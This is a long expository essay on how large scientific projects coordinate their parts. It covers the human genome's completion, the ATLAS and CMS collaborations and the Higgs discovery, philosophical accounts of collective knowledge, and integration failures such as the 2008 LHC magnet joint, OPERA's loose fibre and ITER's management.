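Sulston and Waterston had tried the clone method on the worm before applying it to humans, and other scientists had used it on yeast. The genome project's leaders therefore knew much more about how to divide their work than Groves had in 1942. Even so, the American agency that later became NHGRI began with pilot projects. In 1995 it invited proposals for projects that would together sequence about 3% of the genome, so that it would have a tested method and several experienced groups before it expanded.

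Of the four best-known coordinators, Sulston, Waterston and Lander each worked at a large sequencing centre, so they knew from their own staff what a clone cost and where finishing went wrong. The fourth, Francis Collins at NHGRI, was further from the sequencing but could negotiate for the whole consortium. According to Haussler, Collins arranged in advance with Venter that the two sides would declare a tie at the White House. Once Kent's assembly arrived, Collins phoned and emailed constantly while the international team spent a weekend analysing it.

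The project's leaders could coordinate fairly loosely because the centres seldom needed to know about each other's daily work. They mostly had to agree on regions, standards and the release of data. They intervened in 1998 by putting the draft first, which helped them keep pace with Celera but also left them with the assembly problem that Kent solved. They had backed two assembly efforts, much as Groves had backed several ways of enriching uranium. If Haussler is right, both were failing a few weeks before the announcement, and the program that worked came from a team Lander had recruited for something else. This was lucky, but the leaders deserve some credit because they had brought in people with the right skills and given them the data.

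### The last eight per cent

The centres spent the next few years turning the draft into finished sequence. *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) reports 2.85 billion letters with 341 gaps and about one error in 100,000 letters, a tenth of the rate the Bermuda standard allowed. The sequence covered about 99% of the euchromatin, the loosely packed DNA that contains most genes, but only about 92% of the whole genome, because the project had never aimed to sequence most of the tightly packed remainder.

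Repeats caused most of the remaining problems. Many of the 341 gaps lay near large duplicated segments. The tightly packed DNA includes the centromeres, regions where the same short sequence can recur for millions of letters. A clone of 150,000 letters from the middle of a centromere looks much like its neighbours, so the centres could not use landmarks or enzymes to work out where it belonged. No centre had a way to do this part of the work, so better coordination between them would not have helped.

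The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, a new group of scientists named after the two ends of a chromosome, eventually solved the problem with longer reads. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* describes two kinds. One is about 20,000 letters long and very accurate, so scientists can use rare differences to tell nearly identical copies apart. The other is less accurate but runs from 100,000 letters to more than a million, long enough to span many repeats. A read of this second kind is like a strip of the song that contains the whole chorus and parts of the verses on either side.

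The consortium also chose DNA from the cells of a complete hydatidiform mole, an abnormal pregnancy in which, typically, all the chromosomes come from the father and each pair consists of two nearly identical copies. When two reads differed, the scientists could therefore largely rule out a difference between maternal and paternal chromosomes as the cause. Green had recommended clones partly for the same reason, but these cells offered the advantage across the whole genome at once.

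In 2020 scientists used such cells to complete the X chromosome, the first human chromosome sequenced from end to end. *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* describes how they closed its 29 remaining gaps and reconstructed a centromere of about 3.1 million letters. The consortium published the rest in 2022. *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports a sequence of 3.055 billion letters that covers every chromosome without gaps except the Y, which these cells lacked. The new sequence added nearly 200 million letters to the previous reference and corrected errors in it. Repeats make up about 92% of the sequence that has no counterpart in that reference.

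Even with these tools, an ordinary genome is harder to complete because the maternal and paternal chromosomes differ and scientists have to assemble each separately. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* describes a later project in which scientists did this for 65 people from diverse populations and assembled 39% of the chromosomes from end to end.

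## Shared understanding: how physics collaborations work when no one knows everything

The genome centres could mostly ignore one another's daily work, because finished stretches of DNA join in the same way everywhere. The physicists who designed ATLAS and CMS had to fit all the parts of each detector together, and extra material in one part could spoil the measurements in another. They had no general to settle their disputes, and no one like Oppenheimer, whose colleagues believed he knew everything, to combine everyone's work. Both detectors still worked, and both collaborations found the Higgs boson in 2012.

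### How the work divides

The ATLAS detector is about 45 metres long and 25 metres high, and weighs 7,000 tons. Its main parts lie in layers around the point where the protons collide. The innermost layer, the inner detector, records the tracks of charged particles. Around it is the calorimeter, which measures energy. A particle that hits the calorimeter's metal plates produces a shower of other particles, which liquid argon or plastic tiles register. The outermost layer, the muon spectrometer, tracks muons, heavier relatives of the electron that pass through the other layers. Magnets bend the paths of charged particles, and physicists work out a particle's momentum from how much its path bends.

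Groups of institutes build each part, but no part can answer a physics question by itself, so the collaborations also divide the work into areas that cut across the parts. The constitution of CMS (2015) lists eight detector systems, such as the tracker and the muon detector, each with its own manager and board of institutes. It also lists six areas that cut across these systems, including computing, running the detector and physics analysis. Szilard's task forces would have cut across the Chicago laboratory's divisions in much the same way.

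Much of the work that involves the whole detector is turning its electrical signals into data physicists can use. People write software that reconstructs particles from the signals, calibrate the detector so each signal corresponds to the right energy, and simulate what known physics should look like. Wells (2024) reports that the resulting data at ATLAS are open to every physicist in the collaboration, in *Large Collaborative international scientific endeavours and open science*, a presentation on how CERN and its experiments govern themselves. Someone who spent years building muon chambers can therefore go on to study photons, and already knows from experience how one part of the detector can go wrong.

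### Who is in charge

Nobody at ATLAS can simply order an institute to change its design. Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy (2014) explain in *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* that the institutes keep their own staff and money, and that nobody can enforce the memorandum in which they promise to contribute. Each institute, whatever its size, has one vote on the collaboration board, and decisions need a two-thirds majority. The board elects the spokesperson, who speaks for the collaboration and arbitrates on request, but has no formal authority over its members.

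The technical coordinator has a narrower job, which ATLAS describes as overseeing the construction and integration of the components and making sure that people follow engineering standards. At CMS, a management board under the spokesperson can settle disputes between the groups that build different parts, but it must submit all its important decisions to the collaboration board. In September 2026 CMS still described the collaboration board as the body that makes all major decisions.

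The collaborations also answer to outsiders. A committee of independent experts compares their progress with agreed milestones, and the funding agencies have their own board to oversee their money. *Governance of LHC collaborations* (Wells, 2022) describes what happens when a component has technical problems. An internal review finds the cause, and the technical coordinator or the spokesperson starts work on a remedy. The outside committee exposes the problem, and the spokesperson negotiates a new solution and reports to the funders.

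In 2011 slides, Nessi, then ATLAS's technical coordinator, described "minimal centralized structures", decisions by consensus, and elections for every post every two years. ATLAS's published list of officeholders suggests more continuity. Peter Jenni was spokesperson from October 1992 to February 2009, through the design and construction of the detector, though he shared the post for the first three years. Nessi was technical coordinator for twelve years. Neither could have mastered every part of the detector, but both had far longer than Groves or Oppenheimer to learn how the parts affected one another. Any explanation of how ATLAS managed without a single integrator has to take these long tenures into account.

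### How ATLAS chose its parts

ATLAS began in 1992 as a merger of two groups of physicists, each with its own designs. They could not test the whole detector until they had built it, so they had to choose between designs using simulations and prototypes of single components. They also had to avoid offending the physicists whose designs were rejected, who could leave and take their money and expertise with them.

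ATLAS set up a review panel for each main part of the detector. Each panel included advocates of the rival designs, people who worked on other parts, and sometimes outsiders. One scientist recalled that on the calorimeter panel each side presented its results, then sent the other "nasty questions in writing" and received answers at the next meeting. The advocates of liquid argon had to learn a lot about plastic tiles to think of such questions, and vice versa. The panel found that the two sides had based their simulations on different assumptions, so it waited for results from prototypes. In September 1993 it recommended a calorimeter that combined different technologies.

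Other members of the collaboration could read the panels' documents and object. In 1993 a scientist outside the muon panel wrote to it to dispute an argument he expected it to make. The muon system would need a separate detector to pick out interesting collisions quickly, and this detector would have to measure a second coordinate of each muon's path. The panel might therefore decide that the more precise detector need not measure that coordinate too. The scientist accepted the premises but called the conclusion "not well considered" and pointed out its disadvantages.

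People also noticed when a choice about one part of the detector affected another. The inner detector panel favoured a technology that put more material in front of the calorimeter than the calorimeter group had expected. Some particles would start to shower in this material, so the calorimeter would mismeasure their energy. A few calorimeter scientists responded with a design that could detect these early showers and correct for them.

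Tuertscher and colleagues call the result *interlaced knowledge*, meaning pockets of shared knowledge that overlap within and between groups. One calorimeter physicist might know a lot about a sensor in the muon system, and another might know about the inner detector's cables. Nobody has to learn the whole detector. Several people may understand the same connection between parts, so the collaboration does not depend on any one person noticing a problem. At Los Alamos, by contrast, people often relied on Oppenheimer to see how one group's work affected another's.

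### When the parts did not fit

Late in 1994 the groups agreed on provisional interfaces between the main parts and began working in parallel, but they soon had to change the interfaces. ATLAS had planned a magnet with twelve coils and an opening 10 metres wide, but its cost and risks were much greater than expected. A working group recommended eight coils and an opening of 9.4 metres, which left only 90% of the original space inside the magnet, and there was no longer room for the inner detector's electronics.

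ATLAS formed a task force with members from all three main parts, and told them to take "a global perspective" instead of defending their own part. The members shared details of their meetings with the rest of the collaboration and asked for comments. They decided to leave gaps between the calorimeter and the muon spectrometer for cables and cooling pipes, and the muon group gave up some of its space for the electronics. But the new cables picked up electrical noise where they passed close to power supplies. The task force added shielding, which put more material in the way of particles and could disturb the calorimeter.

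The task force acted as an integrator by changing how the parts divided the space and then dealing with the consequences. For this work, ATLAS needed people who knew enough about several parts to see how a gap for cables would affect energy measurements, but it did not need a permanent office.

A 1997 dispute about cooling shows how this knowledge helped. The inner detector's engineers wanted to use binary ice, a slurry of ice and liquid that removes heat very well from a crowded space. They were not careless about their own job, but they had judged the coolant only by how well it cooled. Scientists who worked on other parts of the detector objected that binary ice would impair their equipment. Their concern led a task force to look harder at the risks, including water leaks, and to propose an evaporative cooling system, which also used less material.

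### The muon panel and the delays

The muon panel worked differently from the others. In 1993 its members listened to presentations of the competing designs, asked few questions, and referred anyone who raised a point again to earlier minutes. In December they recommended a design with little explanation. The losing groups revolted. One influential scientist wrote that the losing side was entitled to "at least one line of comment" on the flaws the panel saw in its technology.

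The collaboration rejected the panel's recommendation. The recommended design looked slightly better on paper, but the panel had overlooked problems with manufacturing it and installing it accurately enough. Scientists who worked on the rival designs knew about these problems and had tried to solve them. After more workshops, the muon groups agreed in April 1994 to develop a new design that used features of all three proposals.

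Tuertscher and colleagues treated the slow start of the muon panel as a natural experiment. They conducted 108 interviews and had minutes of 40 panel meetings, about 128,000 mailing-list messages and 2,419 technical notes. They measured how much each group justified its choices by using software to find notes that resembled a set of words such as "because" and "therefore". They measured how far knowledge overlapped by looking at which topics the same people wrote about. The calorimeter group started well ahead of the muon group on both measures, but the muon group had largely caught up by about 1998.

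They then compared how the two groups' design work went:

| | Calorimeter | Muon spectrometer |
|---|---|---|
| Design tasks delayed by unexpected technical problems | 9% | 14% |
| Average delay of design tasks | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |

These figures are weak evidence that arguing prevents delays. Tuertscher and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison cannot establish causes, although they think their other material supports the inference. The two groups were building very different machines, and the muon spectrometer may have been harder to design. The database of delays also began in 1997, when the muon group was already justifying its choices about as much as the calorimeter group. If its earlier habits caused the delays, they must have done so years later, perhaps through bad decisions that nobody had corrected. And a physicist who has written about two topics may not understand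 how they affect each other.

The individual cases are more convincing because each one shows who knew what. The muon panel overlooked manufacturing problems that its critics knew about, and people outside the inner detector group raised the objection to binary ice. But in these cases, the sharing of knowledge worked or someone noticed that it had not. A connection that nobody noticed would be much harder to find in the minutes.

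Several panels deliberated for one or two years, and a scientist who strongly supported the process called it "very costly" and painful. ATLAS had time for this partly because the collider would not be ready for many years. Groves, who had much less time, got his scientists to shorten their list of cooling methods in a morning.

### Status reports and trust

The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina studied CERN's physicists from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. In *How Superorganisms Change*, she compares a collaboration to a colony of bees, which functions as a single unit. She adds that the comparison is imperfect because a physicist, unlike a bee, can leave and make a living elsewhere.

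In her account, physicists hold such a collaboration together mostly by talking. They constantly give one another status reports on what their group has done, how the equipment reacted and which problems remain. They do this in meetings, over lunch and while jogging in the vineyards near CERN. At conferences, a speaker presents a result on behalf of the whole experiment and may not have worked on it. The speaker has to learn enough about other people's work to present it. When members choose a speaker, they consider who needs to be seen to get a job.

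Knorr-Cetina also noticed that physicists avoid making decisions outright. In 1989 the head of one experiment's online operations worried that its main computer was too old to last another run, and asked the manufacturer what percentage of the time such computers worked at each age. A complete answer would have let the physicists estimate how much data the experiment might lose and compare this with the cost of a new computer, though they would still have had to judge how much lost time was acceptable. As people gather such details, one option starts to seem obvious, and the formal decision often only approves what they already accept.

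She thinks trust replaces much of the supervision that another organisation would need. Physicists expect to work with the same people on the next experiment, so they have good reason to be reliable. The muon revolt suggests that this trust has limits, because the losing groups had worked with the panel's members for months but did not trust a recommendation given without reasons.

Knorr-Cetina concludes that the collaboration as a whole, rather than any individual physicist, knows the result of such an experiment. She calls the collaboration a "collective epistemic subject". The discovery of the Higgs boson is a good test of this idea because we can follow the result from one group to the next and ask what each could check.

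### From a collision to the Higgs boson

In 2012, bunches of protons crossed inside each detector about 20 million times a second. The collaborations could store only a few hundred of these events per second, so a fast system called the trigger permanently discarded the rest. Physicists also kept small samples of events that the trigger had selected by looser rules, to find out what its usual rules were missing.

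A Higgs boson decays almost immediately, and the detectors record only the particles it turns into. About two in a thousand Higgs bosons turn into a pair of photons, particles of light. If the photons have energies E₁ and E₂ and fly apart at an angle θ, the particle that produced them had a mass of

m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ))

Physicists measure both energy and mass in GeV, and a proton has a mass of a little under 1 GeV. Two photons with energies of 80 and 60 GeV and an angle of 129 degrees between them give a mass of 125 GeV.

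Other processes produce far more photon pairs than Higgs bosons do, and nobody can tell whether a particular pair came from a Higgs boson. But the masses of the ordinary pairs are spread smoothly over a wide range, while the masses of pairs from Higgs bosons cluster around one value. So physicists count the pairs at each mass and look for a small bump on a smooth curve.

The person who counts them depends on the people who calibrated the calorimeter. If all the energies are 1% too high, the formula gives a mass that is also 1% too high, 126.25 GeV instead of 125. She can check for this without repeating the calibration. Earlier experiments measured the mass of another particle, the Z boson, very accurately. The Z sometimes decays into two electrons, which leave showers much like those of photons, so if the calibration is good, the mass calculated from these pairs should match the known mass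 of the Z.

This check is incomplete, because electrons and photons behave differently in the material they cross before they reach the calorimeter. To correct for the difference, physicists need to know how much material the inner detector contains. The calorimeter group had worried about this dependence in the 1990s, when the inner detector panel was still choosing a technology.

Both collaborations also looked for Higgs bosons that decay into four electrons or muons. Only about one in 8,000 does this, but few other processes produce similar events. ATLAS found 13 such events near the suspected mass, where it expected about five from other causes. An error in the photon calibration could not have produced extra muons, so the two kinds of decay provided a partial check on each other.

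By December 2011 both collaborations had seen hints of a bump near 125 GeV. Analysts who know where a bump should appear may unintentionally choose rules for accepting photons that make it larger, so CMS hid the relevant part of the 2012 data from its own analysts until they had settled their methods. They first looked at it in mid-June. Groves had also withheld information from people working on a problem, but the CMS analysts knew what was hidden and why, and that they would eventually see it.

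An analysis then has to pass internal review. CMS says its physics coordinator must approve a result before anyone presents it outside the collaboration, and a publications committee guides it through the remaining steps. Someone who asked CMS how it recognises people's work said that reviews sometimes outlast the contracts of the people who did the analysis. The collaboration then risks losing those best able to answer the reviewers.

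On 4 July 2012, Fabiola Gianotti presented ATLAS's results and Joe Incandela presented CMS's. "I think we have it," said Rolf Heuer, CERN's director general. In their discovery papers, ATLAS put the new particle's mass at 126.0 GeV and CMS put it at 125.3 GeV, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV. Both results reached five standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics. Chance fluctuations in ordinary processes would produce an excess that large only about once in 3.5 million experiments.

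That figure accounts for chance but not for mistakes, and a second experiment helped most in guarding against mistakes. ATLAS measures photons with liquid argon and CMS with crystals, and different people calibrated the two detectors and wrote much of their software. Calibration errors could explain both bumps only if two unrelated errors had produced an excess at nearly the same mass. But both collaborations used the same collider, the same theoretical predictions and some of the same simulation programs, so an error in one of these could have affected both.

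Two experiments can also record the same false signal by chance. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported a modest excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, well short of the threshold for a discovery. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The excess disappeared in 2016 when the collaborations collected more data.

### Who knows that the Higgs boson exists

Four years before the Higgs boson was discovered at the Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Michael Nielsen predicted that nobody would fully understand how the discovery was made. In *Science beyond individual understanding*, Nielsen (2008) contrasted it with Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding. Hubble could master the telescope, the measurements of light and the physics he needed. At the collider, Nielsen argued, only a large group of people would collectively understand the separate pieces and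 how they fit together.

He meant that a result from the collider depends on too many difficult ideas, in too many fields, for one person to understand its whole justification "except in broad detail". He did not deny that many people understand what the Higgs boson is. He also did not require anyone to remember every routine detail. No one has memorised the human genome, but he thought some people understood all the techniques scientists had used to sequence it.

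That exception allows for global understanding. A physicist can know that the bump depends on the calibration, and that the calibration depends on the material in the inner detector, without being able to do the calibration or measure the material. She understands how the argument for the Higgs boson works, even though she can't vouch for every step herself.

The philosopher John Hardwig had described her position much earlier, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a certain kind of particle appeared in a bubble chamber. The equipment took perhaps 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

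Hardwig describes such cases as a chain of trust. Suppose Alice knows that the calibration is right. Ben takes her word for it and works out the photon energies. Carla knows how many photon pairs to expect from other processes. Dan takes Ben's and Carla's word and concludes that there is a new particle. Dan has good reasons for his belief, but some of them are reasons to think his colleagues are competent, not evidence about the particle. Hardwig argues that Dan is still rational, because if he insisted on checking everything himself, he would never finish and would end up with cruder beliefs about most things.

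Hardwig offers two answers to whether Dan knows that the particle exists, and lets the reader choose. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows, so that Dan can say "we know" but not "I know". Knorr-Cetina's account fits the second answer.

A physicist at CERN is usually less helpless than Dan appears in this chain. Dan may not be able to repeat Alice's calibration, but he can check whether the electron pairs give the right mass for the Z boson. On ATLAS's review panels, people can test a colleague's work by asking for reasons, even when they could not have done the work themselves. Dan must still trust that somebody recorded the electron pairs honestly, but he can discover some of the mistakes his colleagues might make.

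Ronald Giere, another philosopher, accepted much of Knorr-Cetina's description but rejected her idea that the group itself is a knower. In *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures*, Giere (2002) compares an experiment to steering a navy ship into port. One sailor measures the direction of a landmark on the left and another measures one on the right, each with an instrument much more accurate than the naked eye. Neither learns what the other has found, but both report to people who can work out the ship's position. People and instruments together produce knowledge that no sailor could have produced alone. But the people who plotted the position know where the ship is, so there is no need to say that the ship itself knows.

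Similarly, Giere thinks that no physicist could have produced the result alone, but that each can know it "in a completely ordinary sense" once it exists. *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* argues that a collective knower commits us to a strange new entity for little benefit, while removing the knower altogether cuts knowledge off from the people who have it. The second objection does not really fit Giere's 2002 paper, in which individual scientists still come to know the result.

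Giere did not think there was an objectively correct answer, and the choice probably matters little for running a large project. If the Higgs result had been wrong, someone would have had to know whether to check the calibration, the simulation or the trigger first, and whom to ask about each. Calling the collaboration a collective knower would not have helped anyone find the error.

Another of Nielsen's examples shows that people can vouch for a result without fully understanding it. Mathematicians spent almost thirty years classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote some 500 articles, and Nielsen thought no single person could grasp the whole proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a version that a computer had checked step by step. A mathematician can now be confident of the theorem without following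 the proof or trusting its hundred authors. Physicists cannot check the Higgs discovery this way, because it depends on measurements of real cables, magnets and crystals as well as on logic.

Physicists let computers make some of the intermediate judgments. In 2012, CMS separated promising photon pairs from the rest with the help of a program that had learned from examples. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that such tools create a problem for accounts like Hardwig's. We can trust colleagues partly because we can hold them accountable, and we cannot do that with a program whose workings nobody can follow. But the CMS physicists could test the program on particles they already understood, such as the electrons from Z bosons. They had also chosen to use it, so they would have had to answer for its mistakes.

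## Unowned connections: projects and experiments whose parts did not fit

The Manhattan Project, the genome project and the search for the Higgs boson all reached their goals. That is why people still study how they divided their work, but it also makes them poor evidence that the division caused the success. Suppose nine in ten large projects have a respected director, whether they succeed or fail. Then three randomly chosen successful projects would all have one about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if directors made no difference. To learn whether directors help, we would also need to know how many failed projects had one.

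Failures are hard to study fairly. Some leave few records, and people who investigate embarrassing public failures already know that something went wrong. Some projects also fail for reasons that have little to do with how their parts fit together. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned American particle collider more powerful than CERN's, after spending about $2 billion on it. Its managers made mistakes, but its estimated cost had also more than doubled while Congress was trying to cut the deficit.

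### Many projects at once

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler's first study of research collaborations, in 2005, surveyed scientists from 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with lead scientists at several universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good results than projects at a single university. Projects that combined many disciplines, however, did about as well as those that combined few. Being spread across universities seems to have caused more trouble than combining disciplines.

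Their second study, in 2007, covered 491 collaborations. Members of projects that involved more universities reported fewer coordinating activities and fewer results. A statistical analysis suggested that the lack of coordination accounted for the poorer results. People at five universities need to coordinate more than people who share a corridor, but doing so also takes them more effort, and joining the parts may not be anyone's job.

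The scientists were judging their own projects, and those who had done well may have remembered their meetings more favorably. Groups spread across several universities may also attempt harder problems. The projects were small compared with ATLAS, so the studies provide little evidence about what a full-time technical coordinator can achieve. Examining particular failures can at least show who was responsible for the connection that failed.

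### The joint between two magnets

Physicists first sent protons all the way around the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, an electrical fault wrecked part of the collider. Its magnets steer the protons and carry current without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them within two degrees of absolute zero. In each of the collider's eight sectors, the current runs through 154 large magnets in series, with a soldered joint between each magnet and the next. One joint failed while engineers were raising the current in its sector, during the last such test before the machine was ready for use. CERN (2008) reported that an electric arc punctured the helium vessel within a second.

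Rossi (2010), who led CERN's work on the magnets, explains how the engineers reconstructed the fault. A good joint has a resistance of about 0.2 billionths of an ohm. They estimated that this one had about 220 billionths, a thousand times more. The heat a joint produces is

P = I²R

where I is the current and R the resistance. At 7,000 amps, a good joint gives off about a hundredth of a watt and this one gave off about 11 watts. The day before the accident, the current had stood at that level for a while, and thermometers in the magnets had recorded a rise of 0.04 degrees. The engineers realised what it meant only afterwards.

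Several earlier checks missed the faulty joint. CERN had cooled and tested every magnet before installing it, but the joints between magnets did not exist until the magnets were in the tunnel. Engineers planned to inspect the joints with ultrasound, but the equipment was not fully working until the job was almost over, so they thoroughly inspected only the last sector, where they found a bad joint. An automatic system monitored the circuit for unexpected voltages, but it triggered only at one volt, and the faulty joint produced about two thousandths of a volt.

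The joint alone would have ruined about two magnets. The rest of the damage came from the helium, which poured into the space around the magnets ten times faster than the relief valves' designers had thought credible. DuPont's extra fuel tubes at Hanford had made up for a fault that nobody expected, but these valves had no spare capacity. The pressure pushed magnets weighing tens of tonnes out of line, and they dragged neighbouring magnets with them. CERN had to remove 53 magnets, and the collider stood idle for more than a year.

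One team had the job of soldering the joint, and CERN had planned an inspection. But nobody had worked out how a bad joint would affect the whole machine, including whether the voltage system would detect it and where the helium would go if it did not. Rossi counts "the lack of a global integration approach" among the main lessons, and wanted specialists in superconductivity to work more closely with specialists in joining systems. He had some reason to prefer this explanation, because it does not blame the magnets. But CERN's repairs support it. According to CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), engineers designed a more sensitive detection system for every joint, which took 160 kilometres of new cable, and enlarged the outlets for helium.

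Money and time also played a part. The pipes that supply the helium had arrived in the tunnel 18 months late, and Rossi writes that installing them took people and attention away from preparing the joints. Bad luck explains less of the accident than one failure among about 10,000 joints might suggest. The accident destroyed the joint that failed, so nobody will ever know exactly what was wrong with it, but when engineers examined the others, they found a second weakness in many of them. The copper around the cable, which should carry the current if the cable warms up, was not always in contact with it. CERN therefore ran the collider at half its intended energy at first, and was still running it at little more than half when it found the Higgs boson.

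The engineers also found that in two magnets, a joint made by the manufacturer had far too much resistance. Both magnets had reached full performance when CERN tested them individually and again when it tested their whole sectors, so checking that each magnet worked had not revealed the bad joints.

### The fibre at Gran Sasso

OPERA was an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Its 160 or so physicists wanted to see whether neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, changed type on the 730-kilometre journey from CERN. They had not originally planned to measure the neutrinos' speed. In September 2011 they announced that the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 million nanoseconds to make the trip, so the discrepancy was one part in 40,000. If real, it would have contradicted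 Einstein's theory of relativity.

To time the neutrinos, the physicists had to synchronise clocks in two countries. At Gran Sasso, a receiver on the surface picked up time signals from satellites and sent them down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to the experiment's master clock. The physicists corrected for the time this took, about 41,000 nanoseconds. The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that the team measured this delay in 2006 and checked it in 2007. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer.

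The fibre was not screwed in all the way, so less light got through and the voltage in the receiving circuit took longer to reach the level that set off the clock. The clock ran 73 nanoseconds behind, unnoticed, and every neutrino seemed to arrive 73 nanoseconds early. A second fault partly offset the first. Between signals, the master clock gained 124 nanoseconds per second, which made neutrinos appear late. It reset every 0.6 seconds, so this error could reach 74 nanoseconds, but it was usually smaller because most neutrinos arrived near the start of the cycle. Together, the two faults made neutrinos appear about 60 nanoseconds early. After correcting both, the physicists found no significant difference between the neutrinos' speed and the speed of light.

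Antonio Ereditato, who led the collaboration, had not expected a fibre to fail in this way. "I would have expected that you either get a signal, or you don't," he said in Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics*. He recalled months of checking everything from the satellite receiver to the software, though some checks had to wait because nobody could stop CERN's beam. The physicist Matt Strassler was more critical. In *OPERA* (2012), he points out that in the weeks after the announcement the team mainly re-examined its data analysis and its use of relativity. He suspects it did so partly because outsiders kept asking about those subjects. Outsiders could hardly have suggested tightening a connector.

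The kind of questioning that worked well for ATLAS and CMS would therefore probably have missed this fault. A reviewer who asked why the team believed in a delay of 41,000 nanoseconds would have heard that two different methods had given the same figure, which was a good answer but had since gone out of date. Physicists at CERN had measured one of the main delays at their end three times in two years, but nobody seems to have had the job of regularly remeasuring the delay in the fibre at Gran Sasso.

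The team tried an independent test in the autumn of 2011. CERN sent neutrinos in very short bursts, which made their arrival much easier to time, and they still seemed to travel faster than light. This ruled out most errors in the analysis, but the test used the same fibre and clock as before, so it repeated the errors they had introduced.

Another experiment, LVD, about 160 metres away, offered a better check. A few particles from space cross the mountain almost horizontally and pass through both detectors, so a change in either clock changes the apparent travel time between them. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, used 306 of these particles to show that OPERA's timing had been off by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, from August 2008 to December 2011. The physicists had started comparing the two detectors' records to look for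 very large showers of cosmic rays. By the end of 2010 the detectors had recorded nearly 200 suitable particles, probably enough to reveal so large a shift months before the announcement, but each detector's data belonged to a different collaboration.

Bad luck also helped hide OPERA's mistake. If the fibre had come loose halfway through the measurements, the results would have jumped and revealed the fault. Strassler adds that if neutrinos had arrived more evenly during each clock cycle, the first and second tests would have given different results. Even so, a yearly measurement of the delay would have found the mistake anyway.

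After rumours spread, the collaboration had voted by a large majority to announce the result, calling it an anomaly and asking for help. In March 2012 its member institutions voted no confidence in its leaders by 16 to 13, with some abstentions. This fell short of the two-thirds needed to remove them (Reich, 2012, *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*), but Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned anyway.

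### ITER

CERN employed the people who installed its magnets and could tell them to do the job again. The managers of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, have had much less control over its parts. ITER's purpose is to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release far more energy than it takes to heat them. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly components, which each member orders from its own industry through its own agency. A central body, the ITER Organization, has to assemble them.

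The vacuum vessel is a hollow steel ring that will contain the hot fuel. Under the original plan, European firms would make seven of its nine sectors and a South Korean firm the other two. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* reports that the European and South Korean contractors used different techniques and allowed different margins of error, and that each had to build its own trial pieces. Any change to one component affected others, so proposals went back and forth between the central body, the members and their suppliers. These exchanges had already cost tens of millions of euros.

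In 2013 a team under William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, assessed how ITER was managed. In a summary leaked to the *New Yorker*, the team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), the team called the leadership weak and criticised the lack of a realistic schedule. It also found that the central staff did not think their own success depended on that of the members' agencies. Its recommendations, as Fusion Power Associates summarised them, included fewer senior managers and stronger "systems engineering", which deals with how parts work together.

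In 2011 a review by an Indian team had already raised many of the problems the assessors found, but the ITER Council, on which the members sit, had not solved them. Although the Council had the authority to act, each member also had a national industry and budget to look after. After the new assessment, ITER (2014) announced that the Council had unanimously approved reforms to meet every recommendation. The Council appointed a new director-general, Bernard Bigot, in March 2015.

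Politics explains much of this better than engineering mistakes do. The members chose to pay in components because each wanted to spend its money at home and learn to build fusion machines. Japan got to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the site to Europe, and later named the second, Osamu Motojima. He said that questions of nationality had sometimes stopped him from appointing the best people, though the Council's chairman replied that Motojima could have resisted the pressure. The unreliable schedule also affected funding. The GAO, which audits spending for the US Congress, found that the American cost estimate could not serve as a firm baseline, partly because it depended on the international schedule. The Senate was meanwhile threatening to withhold the American contribution because of that schedule, and a smaller contribution would have delayed the project further.

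A new director and a reorganised staff could not prevent defects in parts that ITER's members were already making. In November 2022 ITER announced that the edges of some vessel sectors differed from the planned shape, so engineers could not weld them together as intended. It also announced that corrosion had begun to crack pipes that cool the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the magnets. In 2023 engineers had to lift out one sector that they had already lowered into place.

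Only the first of these was a failure to fit. It arose because the manufacturer had welded together very large pieces of steel, which distorts them, and the central body had to deal with the result at the joints. The two contractors' different margins were not the cause, since all the sectors delivered by then were from South Korea. The cracked pipes were a manufacturing fault within one component, and a reactor built by a single company could have had the same fault. With better integration, someone might have found both problems in the factory, before the first sector was in the pit.

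In 2008 ITER expected to finish the machine in 2019, but by 2014 most people involved thought 2023 was more likely. A 2024 plan puts the start of research in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the EU's auditors estimated the cost of Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before.

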